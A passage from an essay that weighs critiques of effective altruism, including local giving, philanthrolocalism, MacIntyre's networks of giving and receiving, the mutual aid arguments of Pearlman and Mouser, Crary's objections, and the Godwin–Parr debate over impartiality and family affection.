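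He objects to the gap between a person's daily life and the people that person is trying to help, not to leaving home. If you care most about dying children in Africa or Bangladesh, he writes, you should probably go there instead of to Wall Street. A nurse who leaves Boston for Congo would satisfy him, even though she leaves her own neighbours behind.

First Things' *David Brooks at Howards End* casts doubt on whether closing the gap is enough. The piece connects Brooks with Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer and essayist who built his 2012 Jefferson Lecture on a line about affection from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. In the novel, the well-off Helen Schlegel tries to rescue a poor clerk, Leonard Bast, from trouble that her earlier help largely caused. She knows him and even has his child, yet she never sees him as more than an example of what her class has done to his. A novel can't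 show how often this happens, but most people who have worked with volunteers will have met someone like her.

### Tocqueville and the drainage tiles

In 2014 William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, turned Brooks's worry about one person's character into an argument about democracy. In *The Coming Showdown Between Philanthrolocalism and Effective Altruism*, he quotes the passage on the detached god and contrasts it with "community-embeddedness".

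Schambra thought effective altruists were a greater threat to local giving than the large foundations had been. The foundations let donors choose a cause and then measured which groups served it best, so a donor could always insist on helping Cleveland. Effective altruists compare the causes as well. Schambra granted that this is sensible if results are all that matter, since the choice of cause affects results more than any later fine-tuning. But comparing causes means that a donor has to justify choosing Cleveland. He wanted defenders of local giving to answer with a moral argument, not just say that people may do what they like with their money.

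He took his argument from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville argues that everyone in an aristocracy has a fixed place, with a patron above and dependants below. People there often sacrifice themselves for particular men but rarely think of doing so for mankind. In a democracy, people see their duties to humanity more clearly, but devotion to any one person becomes rarer. "The bond of human affection is extended," he writes, "but it is relaxed." People with enough money to meet their own needs start to believe they owe nothing to anyone.

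Tocqueville thought Americans had found the cure in local self-government. It's hard to interest a man in the fate of the nation, but if someone proposes to run a road across the end of his estate, he sees at once how public business affects him. To get his way he needs his neighbours' support, and they will want his help in return. Since the same people keep meeting, they have to learn to get along. They help one another at first because they must, and with practice they come to like it. Schambra's modern examples are paving a road, getting a zoning variance and laying drainage tiles, all of which force people to deal with neighbours whose views they find obscure or obnoxious.

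A remark by Tocqueville could almost apply to Trigg. He writes that the rich may be glad to do good to the people while keeping them at a distance, but that they could spend fortunes this way without winning anyone's affection, because people want them to give up their pride more than their money. Trigg's aim was to keep children alive rather than to win affection, and a net works just as well if the family never hears of him.

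Tocqueville is an awkward ally for Brooks. He defines individualism as a calm feeling that leads people to withdraw into a circle of family and friends and leave the rest of society to itself. He is worried about the man who adores his children, has his friends to dinner and ignores everybody else. Such a man already has plenty of affection for the people near him, and it does not cure his individualism.

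Schambra also claims more than Tocqueville does. He holds that moral sentiments can grow only in small, immediate communities. Tocqueville held that the heart grows only through people's influence on one another, but he didn't think they always had to meet. Some of the associations he admired were enormous, and some sent missionaries to the other side of the world. When Tocqueville first heard that 100,000 men had publicly pledged to give up spirits, he thought it was a joke, and only later understood the pledge's purpose. Members of such associations lived far apart and couldn't afford to travel, so they relied on newspapers to act together "without having met". The 11,000 people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge resemble those temperance men in many ways. They influence one another, but there is no such mutual influence between them and the families who receive the nets.

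In a shorter piece for the Hudson Institute, Schambra adds that the campaigns for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights all began in local associations. This is good evidence that small groups can teach people to care about large questions. But many abolitionists in Massachusetts used their local meetings to help people hundreds of miles away whom they would never meet.

Most of Schambra's argument is about taking part in local life, and very little of it is about where people give their money. Giving to a museum across town doesn't teach anyone to govern themselves, and Trigg could have sat on a school board while still sending half his pay to the Against Malaria Foundation. The argument applies more strongly to careers. Someone who moves city every three years for a better position, or who gets home at ten at night, won't be at the meeting about the drainage tiles. This is a real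 drawback of some high-impact careers, and of plenty of ordinary ones.

Schambra also questions how much distant givers can know. He cites *The Idealist*, Nina Munk's book about the economist Jeffrey Sachs's projects in Africa. Sachs's centre at Columbia University received encouraging data, while Munk, who spent a long time in the villages, found metal shacks, barren clinics and open sewers. Someone had to visit the villages to discover this, but it didn't have to be the donors, who could learn what had gone wrong by reading Munk. People who give close to home don't necessarily go and look either.

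### What 4,000 donors said

Schambra took comfort in thinking that most Americans already agreed with him. His evidence was Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010), an online survey of 4,000 people with household incomes above $80,000, half of them above $300,000. Households earning over $80,000 made about three quarters of all individual donations.

Hope Consulting found that 85 percent of all respondents said they paid close attention to some aspect of a charity's performance. Only 32 percent cared about performance and also did any research before giving, including 21 percent who looked into performance itself. The best-known figure is the 3 percent who gave according to how well one charity did compared with others. Most of those who did research wanted to make sure that a charity they had already picked was sound.

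Hope Consulting also sorted donors by their main reason for giving.

| Type of donor | Main reason for giving | Share of donors | Share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer | The cause affected them or someone they love | 23% | 17% |
| Casual giver | The charity is well known and giving is easy | 18% | 18% |
| High impact | The charity seems to do the most good | 16% | 12% |
| Faith based | The charity fits their religion | 16% | 18% |
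| See the difference | The charity is small or local | 14% | 10% |
| Personal ties | They know the people, or a friend asked | 13% | 25% |

Schambra concludes that factors other than measurable outcomes drive 84 percent of giving, but that figure is the share of donors outside the high-impact group. Those donors give 88 percent of the money, so he slightly understates his case.

The survey shows that well-off Americans rarely compared charities in 2010 and that it would be hard to persuade them to. It can't show that they were right not to, just as a survey finding that most drivers speed wouldn't show that speeding is right. Schambra knows that he needs a further argument to get from how Americans give to how they ought to give, and he relies on Tocqueville for it.

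The survey doesn't show much local attachment either. Schambra reads the 84 percent as people caught up in a "web of personal relationships", but Hope Consulting estimated that whether a charity worked in the donor's own community carried 7 percent of the weight in donors' decisions, against 33 percent for caring deeply about the cause. Only 24 percent of donors thought contact with the people helped was very important, while 62 percent said the same of how easy it was to donate. A graduate who sends $500 to a university a thousand miles away counts as a repayer, and an employee who gives through payroll without knowing anyone at the charity may count as a casual giver. "Giving to charity should be the easy thing in my life," said one focus group participant. Most donors in the survey weren't effective altruists, but few seem to have been looking for the encounter Schambra values.

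In *The Money for Good study* (2010), GiveWell drew a different lesson from the raw data. It wanted to know whether enough donors cared about evidence to make its work worthwhile, rather than what most donors did. It estimated that donors who compared several charities gave $4.1 billion, and that those among them who considered the amount of good a charity does the most important information gave $554 million. GiveWell pointed out that few television viewers would ask for a show like *The Wire* if polled, yet the show did well.

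### Charity and philanthropy

The word "philanthrolocalism" comes from Jeremy Beer, a writer and publisher. He had presented what Schambra calls its manifesto the year before. Beer uses the word, half jokingly, to mean giving that puts the donor's own place first, including neighbours, churches, businesses, civic groups and natural surroundings. In 2015 he published *The Philanthropic Revolution*, a history of how Americans came to prefer philanthropy to charity.

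Beer's *What is the philanthropic revolution?*, written to introduce the book, distinguishes philanthropy from charity, though most people use the words interchangeably. Beer describes philanthropy as a technology for solving social problems, so a philanthropist has to ask whether a gift works. Charity is a way of bearing witness to a person's dignity, to the ties that join the human family and, for most of its history, to the love of God, so it has to be personal. Beer's example is an article in which a homelessness organisation urged people to stop giving to the homeless because their gifts prolonged the problem. A philanthropist could find this persuasive, but someone who gives a hungry man a meal and sits with him while he eats has fulfilled the purpose of charity, even if the man is still homeless the next day.

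*Charity or Philanthropy?*, a First Things review of the book, summarises Beer's history. Jews and Christians once believed that almsgiving laid up treasure in heaven, which made the beggar almost sacred. Protestant reformers dropped that belief. In nineteenth-century America, religious revival, business ambition and faith in reason persuaded reformers that they could end poverty, and by the end of the century they had developed "scientific philanthropy". Beer credits its practitioners with nearly abolishing some diseases and greatly increasing harvests, but blames them for forced sterilisation and for the idea that caring for particular people and places comes second. He observes that after more than a century of effort and billions of dollars, one family near Philadelphia "still needs a stove".

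Beer and Schambra both link effective altruism to the eugenics of the early foundations through Peter Singer, who has argued that parents may be justified in ending the life of a disabled newborn. This is a weak argument against donating bed nets. People can agree with Singer that distance doesn't matter morally and still think he is badly wrong about newborns, and MacAskill's case for earning to give doesn't depend on that view. Beer's list of philanthropy's successes also suggests that people can give for results without coming to support sterilisation.

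Philanthrolocalism in practice is less personal than Beer's idea of charity. The review's example is the Connelly Foundation, which gives hundreds of thousands of dollars at Christmas to trusted frontline workers around Philadelphia and lets them pass it on as they see fit. The workers know the families they help, but the donors may never meet those families. A foundation could do the same with nurses in Malawi, so Beer needs another reason for donors to give where they live. His definition of charity doesn't supply one, because the human family it refers to includes people in Malawi.

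Charity as a meeting between two people is easier to defend. In an essay on Beer's book, Schambra describes Greg Bradford, an Ohio man with a long history of crime and addiction. One evening Paul Grodell, a former addict, came to Bradford's house and talked with him for hours. Bradford changed his life, and the two men went on to renovate an abandoned school as a refuge for people in similar trouble. Schambra believes Grodell's help worked because he wanted nothing from Bradford except to see him get well, and that this kind of help works only when the helper isn't obsessed with results.

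He may be right about the two men, but a funder could count how many people recover after a visit without spoiling the conversation, as long as Grodell forgets about the count. Schambra also describes a success, and readers would need to know how many other evenings had no effect. One reader, whose church runs a food pantry in Louisiana, replied with a different kind of case. Landlords there could evict tenants for calling the police, even about domestic violence, until a fair-housing group persuaded lawmakers to change the law. The reader expected fewer single mothers at the pantry as a result, and credited the foundations that had paid for the group's work.

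Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a memo by one of President Trump's political advisers, circulating in the White House in September 2026, accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, gives the phrase as "putting shrimp over families". He responds to this complaint about loyalty by citing results, saying that donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives.

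### Learning to receive

Brooks mentions dependence alongside affection but doesn't explain why anyone should want it. Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, had explained this at length in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre's Philosophy of Mercy's Clandestine Work in a Secular World* quotes his complaint that moral philosophers since Plato have failed to give a central place to human vulnerability and people's dependence on "particular others".

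The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* sets out MacIntyre's reasoning. Humans are animals, and they get ill, injured and old. Everyone starts life unable to look after themselves, and most people need physical help again at the end. They also need others' help to learn to think. Small children follow whatever desire they have, and a parent has to teach them that what they want may be bad for them. Adults still deceive themselves, so they need friends who know them well enough to question what they are doing. Even the most independent thinkers needed help to become independent, and they still need it to remain so.

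MacIntyre concludes that people can live well only within what he calls networks of giving and receiving. Each person gets help from some people and gives it to others, at different times and in different ways. A woman who can't repay her parents for nursing her through childhood can still sit with a dying neighbour. Bernacchio (2018), in *Networks of Giving and Receiving in an Organizational Context*, calls these networks non-calculative. They also include people who can give little back. In a passage collected in For Work / Against Work's *Theme*, MacIntyre treats the flourishing of the very young, the very old, the sick and the disabled as an important index of how the whole community is doing.

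This is why MacIntyre counts receiving well as a virtue. People need some virtues to reason for themselves, and others to acknowledge how much they depend on other people. MacIntyre criticises Aristotle for treating self-sufficient superiority as a virtue. Aristotle's great-souled man is happy to do favours but ashamed to accept them. On MacIntyre's account, such a man is wrong about his own life, because he has received favours from the start. The error also does harm, because someone who can't admit a need won't get help with it or hear a friend's correction. Receiving well also takes some skill. People have to ask before their need becomes desperate, thank the helper without resenting the debt, and tolerate clumsy help.

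MacIntyre's account gives the critics a better argument than Brooks's because it doesn't assume that one faculty crowds out another. A donor to a malaria charity gives to families who can't help her in return, tell her she is wrong, or sit with her when she is ill. The relationship is one-way from the start, however warmly she feels toward them. But she may have plenty of other relationships, as Kaufman and Wise did.

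The same argument counts against much direct service. When a volunteer serves soup for an hour and drives home, the help is no more mutual than Trigg's was. If dependence is what matters, she would have to be willing to accept help herself when she needs it, which is roughly what advocates of mutual aid propose.

MacIntyre only partly supports the localists' case. He thought a healthy politics needs small communities, but he also recognized that such communities can be unhealthy. In another passage on the For Work / Against Work site, he warns that relationships of giving and receiving generally also express existing hierarchies, and can become "instruments of domination and deprivation". For example, a daughter who has lived in such a network all her life may give up her own plans because everyone assumes she will nurse her parents.

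He doesn't confine help to the neighbourhood, either. InfoVaticana's *Who is my neighbor?* (2025) highlights his use of Aquinas's idea of mercy, which is grief at another person's suffering as if it were one's own. Anyone who arouses this grief becomes a neighbour, even a stranger. The idea puts the parable of the Good Samaritan in philosophical terms, and it comes close to Singer's pond example. But the Samaritan saw the man lying by the road, and Brooks would ask whether a statistic in a charity's report can arouse the same grief.

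### The reply from 80,000 Hours

In its 2013 reply to the column, 80,000 Hours quoted Brooks's sentence about the faculties and argued against it. People start with affection for those closest to them, it said, and then recognise through reason that every human life counts equally. It concluded that people near and far deserve equal concern, and that effective altruism is therefore "a combination of affection and rationality". The organisation added that people who want to do good often fail because they lack rationality, and that Brooks's article showed the same lack.

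This reply answers part of the objection. Brooks writes as if only the intellect could lead anyone to care equally about a child in Zambia, but a father who knows what it would mean to lose his own daughter can use that knowledge to understand what it means to a father in Zambia. The reply also answers the charge of inversion, since equal concern doesn't rank distant people above nearby ones.

80,000 Hours doesn't answer Brooks's claim about faculties. It explains how affection and reason fit together in an argument, whereas Brooks was predicting what would happen to a person over many years. A student might go into medicine out of pity for the sick and feel very little for her patients by the age of fifty. Her reasons for becoming a doctor would still have been good. In the same way, a donor's case for giving could remain sound while she lost interest in her own sister.

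Effective altruists who accept the reply have their own reason to care whether Brooks is right. If concern for strangers begins as affection for people nearby, a donor who loses that affection loses the source of her concern for strangers. She might keep giving out of principle or habit, but she would no longer combine affection with rationality in the way 80,000 Hours describes. A study of how often this happens would have to follow donors from before they started giving, and question their friends and families as well as the donors. Neither Brooks nor 80,000 Hours cites such a study.

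80,000 Hours answers Brooks's remark about cultivating a "deep soul" with its own experience that this path brings people allies and "meaningful relationships united by altruism". This is thin evidence, because the organisation was less than two years old at the time and had every reason to notice the members who were thriving. But suppose it's true, and that a group of donors share a house, argue about charities over dinner and look after one another when they are ill. Brooks would have little reason to fear for their affections, and MacIntyre would find people who receive as well as give. Beer would still object, because the house could be in any city and the donors might do nothing for their neighbours.

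## The objection from solidarity and mutual aid

Mutual aid groups try to practise the giving and receiving that MacIntyre described, usually among neighbours. People in many towns started such groups on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic, although Black, queer and disabled communities had run them for much longer. Members ask for clothes, mattresses, help with a tax return, or somebody to listen.

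The philosopher Savannah Pearlman describes a request made to a group she belonged to in Bloomington, Indiana. A woman whose teenage daughter had died of cancer hadn't had her hair done since the death, and asked if anyone would come to her house to cut and colour it. Several members offered. In *Solidarity Over Charity* (2023), Pearlman argues that the care in such an exchange is valuable in itself, so it is permissible to help neighbours even if the money would do more good abroad. Like the philanthrolocalists, she favours helping locally, but she hopes that mutual aid will challenge existing institutions as well as strengthen local ties.

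### Whom Pearlman is arguing against

Pearlman argues against effective altruists who believe that doing the most good is a duty. On this strict view, a good act is wrong if the person could have done a better one. An earlier version of her argument, APA Blog's *In Tension* (2022), gives the example of driving a neighbour to the motor vehicle office when the same hour could have gone to serving meals at a food kitchen. On the strict view, the drive is wrong, and so is serving the meals if the volunteer could have spent the hour earning money for a better charity.

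Pearlman cites two surveys of effective altruists to show that many of them think this way. In 2017, 56.6 percent called effective altruism a moral duty and 37.7 percent called it an opportunity. In 2019, nearly 70 percent said they were utilitarians. She calculates that at least 30.4 percent must be utilitarians who see effective altruism as a duty, but the true minimum is about 26 percent, and that assumes the same people answered both surveys. More importantly, people who feel bound to give away a tenth of their income, but free to spend the rest as they like, would also have ticked "moral duty", so the surveys can't show how many accept the strict view.

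Some defenders of effective altruism don't claim that local giving is wrong. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, claims only that doing more good is morally better than doing less. On his view, someone who picks the lesser good may deserve nothing but praise. Pearlman agrees that local giving isn't wrong, but unlike Chappell, she also denies that it is "less than ideal".

### John and the nine children

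Pearlman's main example is John, a homeless man you meet on your way to buy coffee. It's 10 degrees Fahrenheit and snowing, and he has only a thin blanket. He tells you the emergency shelter is closed from 7:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. You could spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him, or send the $8 abroad to treat nine children for parasitic worms, at 89 cents each. Pearlman thinks buying John the meal is morally good.

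She gives several reasons. Only a handful of people will see John that day, while anyone in the world can pay for deworming. You also learn things by meeting him that you wouldn't otherwise know, such as the shelter's hours. And if you decided you could spare $8 and used your phone to give it to a charity while he stood there, you would insult him.

The last reason is the most persuasive, but it depends on what John sees. If you bought your coffee and gave the $8 to charity that evening, you would have treated him no worse than everyone else who walked past. Pearlman would say they failed him too. That may be true, but then her complaint is that they left him cold, and the children abroad can complain similarly of being left ill.

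The example also makes the case for helping John look weaker than it is. Pearlman says that deworming can prevent blindness, but the infections she names, schistosomiasis and intestinal worms, are not known for causing it. GiveWell no longer lists deworming among its top charities. At its figure of $5,500 per life saved through bed nets, $8 buys about one chance in 690 of saving a child. A man did freeze to death beside a park bench in Bloomington one Christmas Eve. If a hot meal on a day like that cut John's risk of dying by more than one in 690, an effective altruist who counts lives equally should buy it. On a milder day, the meal would almost certainly reduce his risk by less than that.

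Pearlman's earlier version errs in the other direction by presenting a choice between a $5 burger for a homeless man and 20 mosquito nets, when $5 won't quite buy one net.

### Can relationship goods go into the calculation?

Pearlman calls solidarity, care and community-building "relationship goods". She thinks that buying John a meal treats him with respect and begins a bond between two people with very different lives. These goods are worth having for their own sake, not only for what they lead to.

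Pearlman considers the obvious reply that an effective altruist might count solidarity as valuable because it can lead to large political changes. She answers that nobody can measure the quality of someone's care or the degree of their solidarity. Even if they could, she says, counting care only for its results would misunderstand it. Someone who valued a friend's care only for what they could get out of it would be exploiting the friend. She adds that solidarity is worth having even when it fails to change institutions, as it often does.

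This objection applies to effective altruists who value the goods of relationships only as a means to something else, but they can also value them as ends. Most already treat a child's life as valuable in itself and still prefer saving two children to saving one. Similarly, a mother who loves her son for his own sake still has to decide whether to go to his football match or visit her father in hospital, and she can compare the two without treating either relationship only as a means.

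The difficulty of measuring care doesn't rule out comparison either. Chappell points out that effective altruists make very rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, so they could roughly estimate the value of care too. Suppose J is the good the meal does for John, R is the value of the relationship goods, and C is the good of treating one child. Helping John does more good if J + R is greater than 9C. Pearlman gives good reasons to think that R is more than zero, but none to think it is large enough to close any gap between J and 9C.

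Some of R may also cost nothing. You could learn John's name and talk to him for ten minutes without spending the $8. He would still be cold, and sympathy from someone who could easily have bought him a sandwich might not feel much like respect. So the meal and the relationship are hard to separate here, but a donor who writes a large cheque to a local hospital can easily provide material help without forming a relationship with the people it helps.

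Pettigrew observes in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* that even donors who care far more about their neighbours can have reason to help strangers, when the same money does strangers much more good. If $40,000 can either provide one guide dog or save the sight of thirteen children, as Kaufman's figures suggest, a donor would have to give the dog's owner more than thirteen times the weight of each child to justify choosing the dog, even if having a dog were as good as being able to see.

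Pearlman's argument therefore doesn't show that local help is best, and she doesn't quite say that it is. She concludes that people have a general duty to relieve suffering, which they can meet by giving to effective charities or by taking part in mutual aid. To show that mutual aid is permissible, she only has to show that people needn't always do the most good. Most people already believe that about $8, though they may be less sure about $5,500. One reader of the APA Blog version compared choosing mutual aid to leaving a child in a pond to chat with a neighbour, which also has value. Pearlman could answer that John is in trouble too, but she doesn't say how much worse off the distant person has to be before the duty stops being flexible.

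### Rescue and political change

In *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, Ricky Mouser (2023) defends mutual aid using premises that effective altruists already accept. He says that donors are on a "firefighter's treadmill", where they pay for the most cost-effective rescue they can find, then for the next one, and never deal with the political and economic causes that keep putting people in danger. He borrows Emily Clough's example of a trial that can show that bed nets reduce malaria, but probably won't show whether free nets make people less likely to press their government to get rid of the disease.

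He thinks donors overlook political change partly because each decides as if acting alone. Suppose a campaign needs 1,000 people to give $5,500 each, and would save 5,000 lives if it succeeded. A donor who assumes nobody else will join should buy bed nets and save one child. If all 1,000 reason like this, they save 1,000 children and miss the chance to save five times as many. As a group, they would save more lives on average by funding the campaign if its chance of success were more than one in five.

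This is a problem for small donors, but a foundation with billions of dollars could pay for that whole campaign by itself. Chappell expects that the movement's large funders would do so if they had good evidence that it would work. He argues that if the critics' evidence shows that political change is the better bet, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for recommending it either. Mouser would largely accept this, but he complains that effective altruists are too attached to numbers to notice other kinds of evidence, including what poor people know about why they are poor.

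Mouser draws on the writer Dean Spade to explain why mutual aid in particular should help. Spade argues that it gets people involved, builds solidarity between them and grows into movements. His best example is the Montgomery bus boycott, when people organised shared rides so they could stay off the buses. Pearlman's group is a smaller example. Its members raised money to replace heaters that people had lost in police raids on homeless camps. Housed and homeless members then went to city hall meetings together and protested against the clearing of camps. An emergency winter shelter later opened, though Pearlman doesn't say how much the group had to do with it.

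These examples support mutual aid as a way of changing a city. It's harder to see how a group in Indiana would reduce malaria in Congo. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, thinks critics are right to blame poverty on bad institutions, and that free health services can weaken public ones. But he also reports that some scholars think decent institutions have to grow from within a country. If they are right, neither donors nor their neighbours can build them from abroad. People in rich countries could try to change their own governments' policies, such as the farm subsidies that hurt poor farmers elsewhere, but Mouser gives no example of a mutual aid group doing this.

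Lechterman also warns that politics has two problems of its own. The methods that identify good health programmes don't work well for judging deep reforms, and affluent people who put more money into politics can drown out everyone else. Mutual aid does nothing to solve the first problem, but it does better on the second because the people who need help take part in deciding what to ask for.

Mouser says he isn't sure how anyone could show that mutual aid beats every other option, but he wants effective altruists to add it to their charitable giving. He recommends it largely for its possible results, and Pearlman thinks valuing solidarity only for its results is a mistake. She also admits that solidarity often fails to bring about broad change. An effective altruist who joined a mutual aid group for Mouser's reasons might therefore have to leave after a few disappointing years, even though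 Pearlman would say the friendships had by then become worth keeping.

### What an impartial observer may miss

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, thinks that effective altruists go wrong before they calculate anything. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she objects to the idea that people should set aside their attachments and treat who gets help as irrelevant. This idea assumes that feelings and loyalties distort how people see the world. Crary draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch to argue that some values are real but visible only to people with the right sensitivities, so people who step back from every attachment may lose sight of things that matter.

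For example, someone who read the woman's request for a haircut as a request for $60 worth of hairdressing would have understood her words but missed what she was asking for. To understand the request, people had to be able to imagine what her year had been like.

Crary also rejects the phrase "the most good". She thinks an action is right when it responds properly to the circumstances, which can mean making people better off or giving them what they are owed. Suppose a man keeps a promise to sit with a dying friend when he could have done more for other people's welfare elsewhere. If keeping the promise was right, Crary wouldn't say that he did the right thing but produced a morally worse result. In her view, there is no ranking of results, independent of morality, by which we can judge how well he did.

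If Crary is right, effective altruists can't simply add relationship goods to their formula as another term. A reader in the forum discussion *Alice Crary's philosophical institutional critique of EA* wondered what it would look like to multiply justice by one weight, benevolence by another, and maximise the total. Crary would answer that this repeats the mistake, because judging what justice requires in a particular case isn't a matter of adding it to something else.

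Her account of perception is plausible for understanding what one person needs, but choosing between people is a different task. A nurse in an emergency department needs sympathy to notice that a quiet patient is frightened, but she still has to decide whom to treat first, and being fond of one patient won't help her decide well. Attachment can also keep people from noticing things. People who love their town may not see how it treats newcomers, and many who would be heartbroken if a child next door died hardly notice when a child dies the same way in Congo. Pettigrew, who has given to GiveWell's charities for years without belonging to the movement, says that the effective altruists he knows feel more dismay than most people at the suffering of strangers and try to take "the view from everywhere".

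Crary proposes correcting a distorted view by listening to people who are suffering. By that standard, parents whose children have malaria deserve to be heard as much as John does, and many of them would presumably ask for bed nets.

People can also compare charities without taking up the standpoint of the universe. Chappell imagines that Oxfam could use the same money to educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Anyone who cares about children can see a reason to choose the 1,000. Crary accepts that benevolence aims at other people's welfare, so she could agree unless justice required something else. She would need to say when it does, but her essay gives little guidance.

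Crary thinks Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist principles, favours groups that seek better conditions within industrial farming because their results are easy to measure. In 2019, six of the eight farmed-animal groups it recommended mainly sought such improvements. She thinks it neglects others, such as vegan organisations that work through churches and markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods.

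Crary later co-edited a book of essays that develops these complaints. Weltman, reviewing it in *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, often can't tell whether the contributors disagree with effective altruists about facts or about values. One activist argues that only people who know Black communities can judge work done there, but doesn't say how effective her own work has been. If she thinks her work does more good than the raters realise, she and the effective altruists want the same thing and disagree about the evidence.

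The critics have a good case that local knowledge matters. Pettigrew cites contributors who explain that campaigns for meat substitutes won't change diets in places where people can't afford the substitutes or have no supermarket nearby. Someone rating charities from another country could easily miss this. But Pettigrew doubts that local knowledge can replace other evidence, because the causes of social problems are often unclear even to the people they harm.

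### People with little to exchange

Effective altruists also have a complaint about fairness. Another reader of the APA Blog piece argued that mutual aid favours people who are well connected, likeable and lucky enough to live among the affluent. Even perfectly run groups could produce unfair results. In a town of 100 households that can each spare $100 a month, the group has $10,000 to share. In a town of the same size where each household can spare only $5, the group has $500, though this town almost certainly has more people in trouble.

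Pettigrew makes a similar point about personal ties. If wealth were spread fairly evenly, looking after one's own circle would do little harm. But wealthy people mostly know other wealthy people, so their loyalty to one another keeps the money among the wealthy.

Pearlman has a reply for people within a single town. Mutual aid doesn't require anyone to give anything back, and members needn't have equal incomes. A working-class man with a truck might help a middle-class woman move house, and someone who can offer nothing this year can still ask for help. Many groups let people ask anonymously, which helps those who are shy or unpopular. Pearlman also adopts Spade's test of whether a project leaves out an especially marginalised group, such as people with criminal records or without immigration papers. She wants mutual aid groups to put such people first.

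She admits that this is hard. Her group had to limit requests for gas cards and stop taking requests for rent because it couldn't meet demand. Organisers burn out, and interest fades when a crisis ends, but people who were poor or disabled before it still need help.

The solidarity critics add that charity, too, excludes people, because donors decide who gets help and on what terms. A shelter, for example, may admit only people who are sober or attend a religious service. Pearlman thinks one-way giving suggests that recipients have nothing to offer, and that aid from mostly white donors to Africans can reinforce an old stereotype of helplessness. Mouser gives some credit to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor families and lets them decide how to spend it. He still thinks it falls short of mutual aid, because the charity chooses where the money goes and the donors never form a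 community with the families.

Recipients may care about this less than the critics do. The anthropologist China Scherz studied nonprofits in Uganda and, according to the forum post *Is effective altruism neocolonial?*, found that many people preferred programmes that gave them food, medicine or money to those that tried to build their capacities. This suggests that they wouldn't want donors to withhold money for fear of demeaning them, though it doesn't show that they enjoyed receiving aid.

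None of this helps the poorer town, or a village in Congo. Mouser replies that people can care especially about their own community without thinking that outsiders matter less, just as they can favour their cousins without thinking that other people's cousins matter less. He adds that groups in different places can work together. Pearlman also wants groups to support one another, but she classes online donations to a distant disaster as charity, because the help goes only one way. By her definition, a family in Congo can receive charity from Bloomington but can hardly take part in its mutual aid. She can accept this, since she doesn't want to abolish charity, but it means that mutual aid in rich countries can't replace the bed nets.

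A third reader of the APA Blog piece suggested working remotely for an employer in a rich country while living in a poor one. The worker could then practise mutual aid with neighbours who needed the money far more than people in Indiana do, and ask them for help when she fell ill.

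## Whether an impartial giver can keep particular loves

Someone who moved to a poor country to practise mutual aid would gain neighbours to help, but she would leave her parents and old friends behind. Impartial givers often have to weigh people they love against strangers who need help more, and critics suspect that anyone willing to do this doesn't love her family as other people do. English writers argued about much the same thing in the 1790s, after William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, posed a thought experiment about whom to save from a fire.

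### Godwin's fire and Parr's sermon

Godwin's *Political Justice* (1793) took the greatest general good as the test of all conduct. In his example, a palace is burning and there is time to save either Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, or a chambermaid. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, which Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of errors and vices. Godwin would save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were his own mother, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) recounts. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'," he asked. In later editions the chambermaid became a valet, who might be the rescuer's father or brother.

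Effective altruists needn't accept all of Godwin's argument. He thought Fénelon's life was worth more partly because his higher faculties made him capable of a more refined happiness, but counting equal benefits equally gives an archbishop's life no such advantage. Effective altruists might still agree with him that the benefit to Fénelon's readers counts. If the stranger in the fire were a doctor on her way to vaccinate a thousand children, impartial reasoning would favour saving her over the rescuer's own mother.

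Samuel Parr, a clergyman, attacked Godwin's view in a charity sermon before the Lord Mayor of London in April 1800, preaching on St Paul's advice to do good to everyone, especially fellow believers. Sydney Smith quotes the sermon at length in *Essays*, a collection of his Edinburgh Review pieces. Parr thought that when people are dazzled by the idea of benefiting the whole species, their relatives, friends and countrymen "drop from the mind". He believed that people who had once decided these relationships mattered comparatively little would never feel as strongly about them again. He was happy for people to wish strangers well and to help them when the chance arose, but he didn't want the happiness of mankind to become a passion.

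Brooks made nearly the same prediction in 2013, and Parr had no better evidence for it. But Parr also suspected that universal philanthropy would give people an excuse to neglect their ordinary duties. This is easier to believe, because people could do so without loving anyone less. A man who misses his mother's birthday to finish a grant report has a more acceptable excuse than one who misses it to play golf, so he may do it more often.

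### What Godwin gave up and what he kept

By the time Parr preached, Godwin had changed his mind about the affections. He had married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft in March 1797, and she died that September after giving birth to their daughter, leaving him with two small girls to bring up. The marriage may not explain his change of mind, because he wrote in December 1799 that he had wanted for more than four years to revise the relevant chapters. That would put his first doubts before he and Wollstonecraft became close in 1796. Thomas (2019), in *William Godwin*, reproduces Godwin's list of three errors in the book, including its condemnation of the private affections.

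In *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), Godwin replied to Parr by separating the motive of an action from the criterion that shows whether it is virtuous. In 1793 he had held that an impartial person would usually do what everyone else does, such as providing for his own children first, but from a different motive. He now thought the motive should usually be ordinary affection as well. He wrote that people can't act at all without feeling. He even expected family life to make a generous man "more prompt in the service of strangers and the public", the reverse of what Parr feared.

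He kept the criterion that an action, however loving its motive, was virtuous only so far as it served the general happiness, and he did not admire a father who would let millions die rather than upset his child for a moment. He didn't ask parents to think about utility while they looked after their children, but he wanted people to remind themselves of it as often as the pious say their prayers. He still thought that Brutus, who put his own sons to death to protect the Roman republic, "probably did well".

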